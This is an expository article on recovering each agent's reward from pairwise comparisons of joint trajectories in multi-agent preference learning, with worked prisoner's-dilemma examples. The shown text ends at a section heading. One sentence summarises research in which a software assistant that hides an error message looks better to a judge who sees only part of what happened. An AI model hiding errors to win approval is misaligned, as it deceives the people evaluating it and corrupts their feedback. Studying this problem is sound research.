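# Recovering individual agents' rewards from pairwise comparisons of joint trajectories

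## What are individual rewards, joint trajectories and pairwise comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. For most practical tasks, it is hard to write a reward function that does not also reward unwanted behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the function from comparisons. A judge, often a person, looks at two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. Developers of large language models use this procedure and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

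Researchers have begun to apply preference learning to groups of agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, train teams of language-model agents on collaborative writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, using choices between two joint attempts at the same task. Each agent in a group may have its own reward function, and these may conflict, so it is not obvious at first whether comparisons of joint trajectories contain enough information to recover every agent's reward function or only some mixture of them.

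### Markov games

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for this kind of data. The game has $n$ agents and a shared state $s$. At each step, all agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s, a)$. The game ends after $H$ steps.

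The function $r_i$ is agent $i$'s individual reward. It takes the whole joint action as input, so agent 1's reward may depend on what agent 2 does. The team reward at each step is the sum of the individual rewards at that step.

A joint trajectory is a record of the states and of all the agents' actions over a stretch of time, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots)$. It contains no rewards. Agent $i$'s return on a trajectory is the sum of its rewards over the steps,

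$$G_i(\tau) = \sum_t r_i(s_t, a_t),$$

and the team return is the sum of the agents' returns. (Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a fixed number of steps one can leave it out.)

A policy gives an agent's action probabilities in each state. A set of policies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap, which is the sum of the most that each agent could gain by such a change. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

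### A game with two agents

A small game illustrates most of what follows. Two agents each cooperate (C) or defect (D). An agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Defecting changes neither reward. Let $c_i = 1$ if agent $i$ cooperates and $c_i = 0$ if it defects. The individual rewards are then $r_1 = 3c_2 - c_1$ and $r_2 = 3c_1 - c_2$. In the table, agent 1's reward comes first in each cell.

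| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 either way, and the same holds for agent 2, so DD is the only equilibrium. But an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 3, which raises the team reward, the sum of both agents' rewards, by 2. The team reward is therefore 4 for CC, 2 for CD and DC, and 0 for DD. CC has the highest team reward but a Nash gap of 2, because each agent could gain 1 by defecting alone.

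This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case of a social dilemma. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for situations in which behaviour that is rational for each individual conflicts with the welfare of the group. Its experiments involve a larger social dilemma, in which agents harvest apples whose regrowth rate depends on how many remain nearby.

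The two agents can also play several rounds, which gives longer trajectories. If the state never changes, it doesn't record earlier moves, so a policy cannot punish a past defection, and defecting in every round is still the only equilibrium. If the agents play CC, DC and DD over three rounds, agent 1's return is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, agent 2's is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the team return is 6.

### Why ask for comparisons?

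A judge can pick the better of two recordings without using a numerical scale. Scoring each recording would require one, and a person who scores hundreds of recordings has to keep the same scale in mind throughout. Two people may also use the scale differently.

Writing the reward by hand is even worse. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) explain that a reward given only when the task is complete gives the agents little to learn from, while designing rewards for intermediate steps takes expert knowledge of the domain, especially when the agents have different roles. They also note that some desirable qualities, such as graceful motion, cannot be written as a formula. Caftory and colleagues add that goals such as equality or sustainability belong to the group as a whole and often become visible only at the end of an episode,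 while the agents need guidance at every step.

These arguments are largely about people, but most of the multi-agent experiments don't use human judges. Zhang and colleagues simulate their labels from known returns. Caftory and colleagues compute a social metric for each episode and prefer the episode with the higher value. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) takes its labels from rules and large language models. Such work can show that comparisons are enough to train a team, but it provides much less evidence about how well a person would judge recordings of one. Mu and colleagues doubt that a person would do this well, noting that in a multiplayer battle game the judge would have to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once.

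### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how the judge chooses. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference in returns:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(G(\tau) - G(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the difference between two returns, into a probability. Equal returns give 0.5. In one round of the game, agent 1's return is 3 from DC and 2 from CC. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the judge, asked which is better for agent 1, picks DC about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95.

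The formula can also be inverted, so if the judge picks $\tau$ with probability $p$, the difference in returns is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds. This is possible because the judge is inconsistent. A judge who always picked the higher return would reveal the order of the trajectories but nothing directly about the size of the gaps. Some experiments use labels of that kind. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the annotator marks the trajectory with the higher return as the winner and discards ties. Caftory and colleagues give comparisons with a larger gap in the metric more weight in training, which restores some information about size.

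*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) multiplies the difference in returns by an extra factor $\beta$, which measures how reliably the judge follows the returns. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone cannot distinguish a change in $\beta$ from a change in the scale of the rewards. Setting $\beta = 1$, as above, fixes the unit of reward so that when two returns differ by one unit, the judge prefers the trajectory with the higher return 73% of the time.

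Lang and colleagues say the Bradley-Terry model is false in practice, but they regard it as an optimistic assumption because they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive from it. The model also can't fit a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it requires the log-odds of A over C to equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) cites an argument that a general function of the pair, with no underlying reward, is often the better model. This would undermine the aim of recovering rewards, since there would be no underlying reward to recover.

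### One label for each agent, or one for the team

With several agents, "which is better?" is an incomplete question. Better for whom? A per-agent label answers it for one named agent:

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_i(s_t, a_t) - \sum_t r_i(s'_t, a'_t)\Big).$$

A team label is a single judgment for the group:

$$P(\tau \succ_{\text{team}} \tau') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \sum_i r_i(s_t, a_t) - \sum_t \sum_i r_i(s'_t, a'_t)\Big).$$

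The first formula sums over time only and is written once for each agent. The second sums over both time and agents before the comparison. The choice between DC and CC gives a numerical example of the difference.

| Better for | Return in DC | Return in CC | Difference | Probability of choosing DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Agent 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 |
| The team | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

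The team's difference of −2 is the sum of the two agents' differences, 1 and −3, but one cannot recover those two differences from the sum alone.

Zhang and colleagues use per-agent labels. So do Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, where each pair of trajectories has $n$ labels, one for each agent. Bui and colleagues use team labels, as do Liu and colleagues. Both groups model a single shared reward $r(s, a)$ with no agent index, which is the inner sum of the second formula treated as one function.

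Caftory and colleagues try two versions. In Joint-Episode, the model adds up predicted rewards over all agents and steps and compares the totals, as in the second formula. In Local-Trajectory, the model compares one agent's record with another's, which looks like the first formula. But the label still comes from the outcome of the whole episode, so it is a team label attached to individual records. In the small game, the team prefers CC to DC, so this method would mark agent 1's defection as the worse record, even though agent 1 earned 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

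### What unlimited data would fix

If a judge answered every possible comparison any number of times, always following the assumed model, an analyst would know all the choice probabilities exactly. The reward is identifiable if only one reward function produces those probabilities. Usually several do, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats this case. It models a data source as a function $f$ from rewards to data. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and the data determine the reward "up to" the transformations that turn one indistinguishable reward into another. The same definition covers other data, including the observed behaviour from which inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes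 a feasible set of rewards for each agent.

Adding 5 to all four of agent 1's payoffs raises the agent's returns on any two trajectories of equal length by the same amount. The difference between the returns doesn't change, and neither do the comparison probabilities, so no number of such comparisons can show whether the 5 was added.

Estimation error is a separate problem, and more data does reduce it. With 100 answers on whether DC or CC is better for agent 1, an analyst can estimate the true difference of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.02. Even a model that predicts the judge's choices perfectly may contain the wrong reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves this for a model whose reward has several dimensions. With three or more dimensions, infinitely many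 parameter settings give the same choice probabilities.

It also matters that the judge follows the assumed model. Nika and colleagues let an attacker alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Their bounds on the Nash gap contain one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another that depends on $\epsilon$, which more data does not reduce if the share of corruption stays the same. Lang and colleagues study a judge who sees only part of what happened. A software assistant that hides an error message may look better to such a judge than one that leaves it on the screen, and an algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything can then infer the wrong returns even with infinite data.

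How much ambiguity in a reward is tolerable depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues point out that for computing an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. In the two-agent game, one only needs to know that defecting gives each agent 1 more to predict mutual defection. One also needs to know about the 3 to see that the pair would do better by cooperating.

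### Reward and credit

An individual reward represents an agent's assumed objective. Credit is the share of the team's result attributed to an agent or a time step. The two are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to agents, and those numbers may add up to the same total.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects. Their individual rewards are −1 and 3, so the team reward is 2. An agent's credit can be measured as how much lower the team reward would have been if that agent had defected. Agent 1's credit is 2, because the team reward would have been 0 without its cooperation. Agent 2's credit is 0, because it defected anyway. The individual rewards and the credits both sum to 2, but they rank the agents in opposite order. The credits also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is cooperation instead of defection, agent 2's credit is −2.

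Methods for estimating what an agent wants and methods for assigning credit can both use Bradley-Terry formulas. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for cooperating agents, compares the agents with one another at a given step, fits a Bradley-Terry score to each, and uses the score as that agent's credit. This score does not estimate what the agent wants, even though the formula is the same.

Labels about a single agent can also reflect either that agent's own reward or its contribution to the group. Mu and colleagues give every agent its own judge, but ask the judge which recording better reflects the agent's contribution to the collective goal. In a comparison of CD with DD, a judge asked which is better for agent 1 should lean towards DD, where agent 1 gets 0 instead of −1, while a judge asked where agent 1 contributed more should lean towards CD. A reward function fitted to the second judge's answers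 would reward agent 1 for cooperating, even though cooperating lowers its actual reward by 1 each time.

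## If every agent has its own comparison labels, how much of its reward can be recovered?

Suppose one judge gives unlimited Bradley-Terry labels for agent 1, and another does the same for agent 2. An analyst can then study each agent's reward separately, because each agent's labels depend only on that agent's return. Agent 2 affects agent 1's labels only through its actions, which are part of the joint action. Mathematically, agent 1's labels are those of a single agent whose "action" is the joint action, so many single-agent results still apply.

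The analyst can recover most of agent 1's reward function. A constant stays unknown, and in games where the state changes, some of the timing of the rewards does too. In most cases, neither affects how the agents should play.

### From labels to returns

Because the logistic function can be inverted, the log-odds of each choice give the difference between agent $i$'s returns on the two trajectories. Comparing every other trajectory with a reference trajectory $\tau_0$ therefore gives each return as $G_i(\tau_0)$ plus a known number, but comparisons cannot determine $G_i(\tau_0)$. As Lang and colleagues state, the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

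In one round of the two-agent game, three comparisons are enough for agent 1.

| Comparison | Difference in agent 1's return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| DC over CC | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.731 |
| CC over CD | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 0.953 |
| DD over CD | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.731 |

Agent 2 cooperates in both recordings of the first comparison, so the log-odds of 1 are the reward agent 1 gains by defecting. In the comparison of CC with CD, agent 1 cooperates both times, so the log-odds of 3 are the reward agent 1 gains from agent 2's cooperation. The judge never has to say whose action caused the difference, because the analyst chooses two recordings that differ in only one agent's action.

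### From returns to rewards

A return is a sum, and comparisons only give differences between sums. To see what this implies for the individual rewards, let $N_\tau(s,a)$ be the number of times the state $s$ and joint action $a$ occur together in $\tau$. Then

$$G_i(\tau) = \sum_{s,a} N_\tau(s,a)\, r_i(s,a),$$

and each comparison gives one linear equation, whose coefficients are the differences in visit counts $N_\tau - N_{\tau'}$. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix $D$, and the log-odds for agent $i$ as a vector $\ell_i$. The data then amount to $D r_i = \ell_i$. For the three comparisons in the table,

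$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r_1(CC)\\ r_1(CD)\\ r_1(DC)\\ r_1(DD)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both judges compare the same pairs, agent 2 has the same matrix and a different right-hand side, $(-3, -1, -3)$.

Two reward functions fit the same labels if and only if their difference $x$ is in the null space of $D$, meaning $Dx = 0$. The three rows of $D$ force the four entries of $x$ to be equal, so the null space contains only constant vectors. Three labels per agent, each known exactly, therefore recover both payoff tables up to one constant for each agent. This doesn't establish whether the two judges' units of reward are comparable. Leaving out comparisons removes rows from $D$, which can enlarge the null space but never shrink it.

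### Constants

If every trajectory has $H$ steps, its visit counts add up to $H$, so every row of $D$ adds up to zero. A vector that adds the same constant to every reward is therefore always in the null space of $D$.

Comparing trajectories of different lengths removes the ambiguity about a constant added to every reward. If the judge compares two rounds of CC with one, the difference in agent 1's return is $4 - 2 = 2$, and the judge prefers the longer trajectory with probability 0.88. With 5 added to every reward, the difference would be 7 and the probability above 0.99. But the judge must then decide whether an additional round is better for agent 1 than no round, and most data sets contain no such comparison.

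Rewards may also change with the time step, so that DC in round 1 is worth something different from DC in round 3. Agent 1 then has 12 unknown rewards over three rounds of the game, four in each round. Two trajectories that differ only in round 2 give a difference between two of that round's rewards. But every trajectory contains exactly one joint action from round 2, so comparisons can't determine a constant added to all of that round's rewards. The same holds for the other rounds, so comparisons determine nine of the twelve dimensions and leave one constant per round free. For example, adding 10 to all of round 1's rewards and subtracting 4 from all of round 2's would raise every return by 6 and leave the comparisons unchanged.

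### Moving reward between time steps

When the state changes, reward can also move between steps by an amount that depends on what happened. For example, suppose the two agents play three rounds, and the state records the round and whether agent 2 cooperated in the previous one. Agent 1's original reward is $3c_2 - c_1$ in each round. A modified reward function gives agent 1 the 3 from agent 2's cooperation one round late, except that it still gives the 3 for cooperation in the last round at once.

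| Trajectory | Agent 1's original rewards | Rewards with the delay | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC, DC, DD | 2, 3, 0 | −1, 3, 3 | 5 |
| CC, CD, DC | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 |

The two reward functions assign different rewards in the first round and a later round of each trajectory, but the returns are the same. A judge picks the first trajectory with probability 0.731 under either function, and the probabilities also match for every other pair of complete trajectories. No number of labels on three-round games can therefore show when agent 1 benefits. For the same reason, an algorithm can sometimes smooth rewards over time without fitting the labels any worse.

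The delay is a case of potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Along a trajectory, each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is −3 in rounds 2 and 3 if agent 2 has just cooperated, and 0 in all other states, including the start and the end. Potential shaping is in the null space if $\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$ is the same for all trajectories that the judge compares. This holds whenever they all start in the same state and $\Phi$ is zero wherever they end.

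The constants from before fit this pattern too. If $\Phi$ depends on the round and on nothing else, shaping adds one constant per round.

The added term depends on the next state, but $r_i(s,a)$ does not. A reward of this form can include the term only if the state and joint action determine the next state, as they do here, or if $\Phi$ has the same value at every possible next state. Randomness in the game therefore reduces the ambiguity for rewards of this form.

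### The theorem for complete trajectories

Skalse and colleagues consider one agent with finitely many states and actions, infinitely long trajectories, a known discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state. They prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible initial trajectories determine $R$ up to "$k$-initial" potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. With discounting, the shaping term is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

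An initial trajectory begins in a state where an episode can start, and it is possible if each of its transitions has positive probability. "$k$-initial" means that $\Phi$ equals $k$ in every starting state. The function $\Phi$ must also be zero in terminal states, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. A transition is unreachable if no possible initial trajectory contains it. A mask of unreachable transitions lets their rewards take any value, since those rewards never enter a return.

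The condition on starting states is necessary because shaping lowers a trajectory's return by $\Phi(s_0)$. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing trajectories that begin in each would reveal the difference.

Most of the proof shows that two reward functions whose returns differ by a constant must be related by shaping. Suppose the returns under $R$ and $R'$ differ by $k$ on every possible initial trajectory. Take a reachable state $s$ and a fixed path to it from a starting state. For every continuation from $s$, the total difference is $k$ and the path contributes the same amount to it, so the difference on the continuation must also be the same. That difference depends only on $s$, and Skalse and colleagues use it as the potential $\Phi(s)$. Comparing the continuation from $s$ with the one from the next state $s'$ then gives $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') -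 \Phi(s)$.

The argument uses only sums of rewards along trajectories, so it doesn't matter who chose the actions. If we take $a$ to be the joint action and $R$ to be $r_i$, the theorem covers agent $i$'s labels in a Markov game. Each agent has its own potential $\Phi_i$, and the potentials need not be related.

Comparisons of shorter fragments give more information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if the judge compares trajectory fragments of every length, starting anywhere, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain unknown. Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the log-odds divided by $\beta$ equal the transition's reward. Comparing two nonempty fragments can also help. In the delayed example, if the judge sees only the first round and compares CC with DD, the two reward functions give different preferences. Under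 the original rewards, agent 1 gets 2 from CC and 0 from DD, and the judge prefers CC with probability 0.881. Under the delayed rewards, agent 1 gets −1 from CC and 0 from DD, and the probability is 0.269.

### Why a consistent judge is less informative

All of this relies on the judge making mistakes. Without them, the labels give only the order of the returns. For one round of the game, agent 1's order from best to worst is DC, CC, DD, CD, and it would be the same if agent 1's reward for DC were 100 instead of 3. Agent 1 would still defect, but the team reward for DC would be 99 instead of 2, so we can't tell from the order alone whether mutual cooperation is best for the team.

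Longer trajectories restore some of the lost information. Over two rounds, agent 1 gets a return of 2 from both DC followed by CD and CC followed by DD. A judge without noise reports a tie, which rules out the payoff of 100. Skalse and colleagues find that how much such a judge reveals about the reward depends on the environment. When the judge compares fragments, multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the labels. At most, the labels also allow any change that preserves the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero. For complete trajectories, they show only that the ambiguity includes at least that of the noisy case plus rescaling.

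Without the sizes of the reward differences, optimal behaviour can be uncertain. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize exceeds 10. A noiseless judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the labels don't show which action is optimal. In a Markov game, the other agents' random choices turn an agent's action into this kind of gamble even if the state transitions are deterministic.

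Bradley-Terry noise solves the problem in principle but may not help much in practice. When the judge compares winning with safety, it mistakenly chooses safety with probability about 0.00002 if the prize is 11 and 0.00012 if the prize is 9. Distinguishing these prizes would take tens of thousands of answers. Skalse and colleagues describe another kind of question, in which the judge compares probability distributions over trajectories. If the judge ranks these by expected return, even noiseless answers determine the reward up to rescaling and the ambiguity that remains in the noisy case.

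### Best responses and equilibria

The remaining ambiguity usually doesn't change how the agents ought to play. If two reward functions for agent $i$ produce the same labels on all complete trajectories, their returns differ by one constant. An expected return is an average of returns, so agent $i$'s expected return differs by that constant too, whatever policies the agents follow. The amount it could gain by switching policy is unchanged, and so are its best responses. If this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria and the Nash gap also stay the same. Lang and colleagues use the single-agent version of this argument to conclude that fully observed comparisons determine the optimal policy.

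For potential shaping, researchers proved the result well before anyone applied it to preference data. Their aim was to speed up learning by adding helpful intermediate rewards without changing the game. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, fix the policies of all agents except $i$ and compute agent $i$'s discounted return with the shaping terms included. Everything cancels except the potential of the first state:

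$$G_i^{\Phi}(\tau) = G_i(\tau) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the first state, so all its policies lose the same amount and their ranking is unchanged. This holds no matter how many of the other agents have shaped rewards.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the same result and a converse. If a bonus depends on the current and next state but is not of the potential form, it changes the equilibrium in some game, though not necessarily in every game. Their example has a direct route and a detour between the same two states. Under a potential, both routes would have the same total bonus. If the detour instead earns 2 more in bonuses but 1 less in original reward, adding the bonuses makes the agent switch from the direct route to the detour.

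Agents may behave differently even when a game's equilibria are unchanged, because a game can have several equilibria and learning agents may settle on any of them. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a coordination game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one, in which the agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 otherwise. Pairs of agents that learned without shaping reached the best equilibrium in 72% of runs. They reached it in every run with a potential that encouraged coordination. When the potential encouraged mismatched actions, they never reached it and settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium. A bonus that was not potential-based led them to mismatch consistently, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. So two reward functions that no judge's labels could distinguish may lead to different results when agents train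 on them.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts shaping with a bonus that rewards agent 1 when agent 2 does well, which changes whose reward counts. If both agents in a prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Per-agent labels would reveal this change, because in the two-agent game the probability that agent 1's label favors DC over CC would fall from 0.731 to 0.119.

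### When shifts do matter

Adding a constant to an agent's reward in every round is harmless only if the agents can't control how long the game lasts. Suppose the judges compare only trajectories of equal length, but either agent can end the game after any round. Agent 1's rewards then fit the labels perfectly whether we subtract 5 from each of them or add 5. If we subtract 5, the agent loses at least 2 in every further round, so it should end the game as soon as it can. If we add 5, it gains at least 4 in every further round, so it should never end the game.

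Knox and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If a learned reward function turns the −1 into +1, the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever. They report that, with both simulated and human preferences, reward learning from summed returns failed catastrophically in their grid worlds unless they corrected for this. They also suspect the problem partly explains why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

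The timing of rewards matters if the judge and the agents discount differently. Suppose an action gives agent 1 a reward of $-1$ now and $1.05$ at the next step. A judge who adds up rewards without discounting gives the same labels as if the action gave $0.05$ immediately. An agent with a discount factor of $0.9$ should decline the original action, which it values at $-1 + 0.945 = -0.055$, but accept the immediate $0.05$. Labels on single steps contain no information about discounting, as Knox and colleagues point out, so the discount factor has to come from somewhere else.

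A delay can also change incentives at the end of a trajectory, but here the change can be detected from the labels. Suppose the reward that agent 1 loses by cooperating is subtracted one round late, and the game ends before the last subtraction. Agent 1 then loses nothing by cooperating in the last round, so it no longer has a reason to defect there. In terms of potentials, $\Phi$ is not zero at the end. A judge comparing two trajectories that differ only in agent 1's last action would now be indifferent, whereas without the delay the judge would prefer the one with defection 73% of the time.

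A learned reward function may also be used in a different game. The delayed rewards in the three-round example are correct only because the state reliably records agent 2's last move. In a game where the record sometimes failed, agent 1 would miss some of those rewards, and the returns would no longer match those from the original rewards. The rewards for situations that were unreachable in the first game are also unconstrained, and those situations may be common in the second.

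### What if people judge by regret?

The derivation so far assumes that the judge adds up rewards. Knox and colleagues think this is often wrong. In their example, two clips show a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return, because the scrape lowers the return of the second and the crash has not happened yet in the first. Most people would probably prefer the second.

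They propose that people compare regret, the amount by which a clip's decisions fall short of optimal ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau') - \text{regret}(\tau)\big).$$

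If nothing is random, a clip's regret simplifies to $V^*$ at its start minus its return minus $V^*$ at its end. For two clips that begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the difference in regret is then the difference in return with the sign flipped, so the two models agree. They can disagree when clips stop before the episode ends or when outcomes are random.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise in the judge's choices. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof does not guarantee that the labels identify the reward function itself.

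They also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who first learned the rewards as amounts of money and then watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid. On held-out data, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed returns and 0.69 for guessing. This means it typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% and 50%. The improvement is real, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in returns, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, as the regret model implies. Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on large portions of the data, but with small portions the regret model did so more often.

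The evidence concerns one task with one agent. Regret is more difficult in a game, because what is optimal for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 does. The agents move simultaneously, so agent 2's move is a matter of luck from agent 1's point of view. Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 gets one unit less by cooperating than by defecting, so its regret is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

| Comparison for agent 1 | Judge follows returns | Judge follows regret |
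|---|---|---|
| DC over CC | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| CC over CD | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| DD over CD | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The comparison that showed how agent 2's cooperation affects agent 1 is now uninformative. An analyst who wrongly assumed summed returns would infer the reward $-c_1$ for agent 1 and, from similar labels, $-c_2$ for agent 2. These rewards correctly predict mutual defection, but they also make it the best outcome for the team when it is the worst.

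Whether a real judge would behave like this depends on how the judge treats luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training and the wording of the question can influence which they judge. A judge who counts what actually happened, using the formula for the case without randomness, would again prefer CC to CD with probability 0.953. The delivery task had no randomness and no second agent, so we can't tell from the human data whether a person watching a game would judge the decisions or the outcome.

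## If one label judges the whole team, can the individual rewards still be recovered?

Team labels alone are not enough to recover the individual rewards. Unlimited team labels determine the team reward about as well as per-agent labels determine one agent's reward, but they contain no information about how the team reward divides among the agents. Recovering the individual rewards therefore requires an assumption about them, usually that each agent's reward depends only on its own action. This assumption gives an almost unique answer, but one that can have the wrong sign.

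### Why the split stays open

The team reward $R(s,a)$ is the sum of the individual rewards. The log-odds of a team label are the difference between two team returns, so they depend on the individual rewards only through $R$. The results for one agent's labels therefore apply to $R$, with the same unknown constant and the same ambiguity over time.

Now take any functions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of the state and joint action that satisfy

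$$\sum_i d_i(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

and replace each $r_i$ by $r_i + d_i$. The team reward is the same at every step, so every team return and every label probability is the same too. Conversely, if two sets of individual rewards have the same sum, their differences are functions of this kind.

In a game with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ joint actions, we can choose $d_1, \dots, d_{n-1}$ freely, which fixes $d_n$ as minus their sum. That leaves $(n-1)|S||A|$ free dimensions. With ten agents and two actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions, so each state has 10,240 individual rewards. The labels determine at most 1,024 combinations of these, leaving at least 9,216 dimensions free.

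More team comparisons don't help recover the individual rewards. In the matrix notation used for per-agent labels, team labels give $D(r_1 + \dots + r_n) = \ell_{\text{team}}$. New comparisons add rows to $D$, but $D$ always multiplies the sum of the rewards. One round of the two-agent game has eight payoffs, and team labels give three independent equations. Of the five remaining dimensions, four describe how the team reward is split between the agents, and one is a constant added to the team reward. Per-agent labels on the same pairs give six independent equations and leave only an unknown constant in each agent's reward.

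Asking the judge a different question doesn't help either, as long as the answer depends only on the team reward. Exact numerical scores for the team, rankings of many trajectories and comparisons weighted by the size of the gap are all computed from team returns, and Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity inherits the ambiguity. So none of them can determine how the reward is split among the agents. Shorter recordings can show when the team earns reward, but not how it is split, because the $d_i$ cancel at every step.

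An algorithm that fits separate reward functions will still output some split. The loss depends on $r_1(s,a)$ and $r_2(s,a)$ only through their sum, so its gradient is the same with respect to each. If the algorithm uses gradient descent, every update changes both rewards by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its initial value. If all the rewards start at zero, the result is an equal split.

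An experiment in Bianconi's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, shows this happening. The thesis studies one agent with several objectives, but the algebra is the same if we treat each objective as an agent. One of its models of the judge, Model C, uses only the sum of the objectives. Bianconi simulated such a judge, with two objectives that each weight three features of a trajectory, and fitted Model C to 4,000 labelled pairs.

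| Feature | True weights in the two objectives | True sum | Fitted weights | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 1.65, 2.14 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 2, −1 | 1 | 0.26, 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3, −5 | −2 | −1.08, −0.39 | −1.48 |

(The thesis prints the −5 as 5, but its fitted models make sense only with the minus sign.) The fitted sums are all about three quarters of the true ones, so the model recovered the sum up to scale. The individual weights are far off, and two of the six have the wrong sign. Bianconi explains that the gradients for the two objectives are always identical and that their fitted weights tend to become alike.

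### Rival splits of the two-agent game

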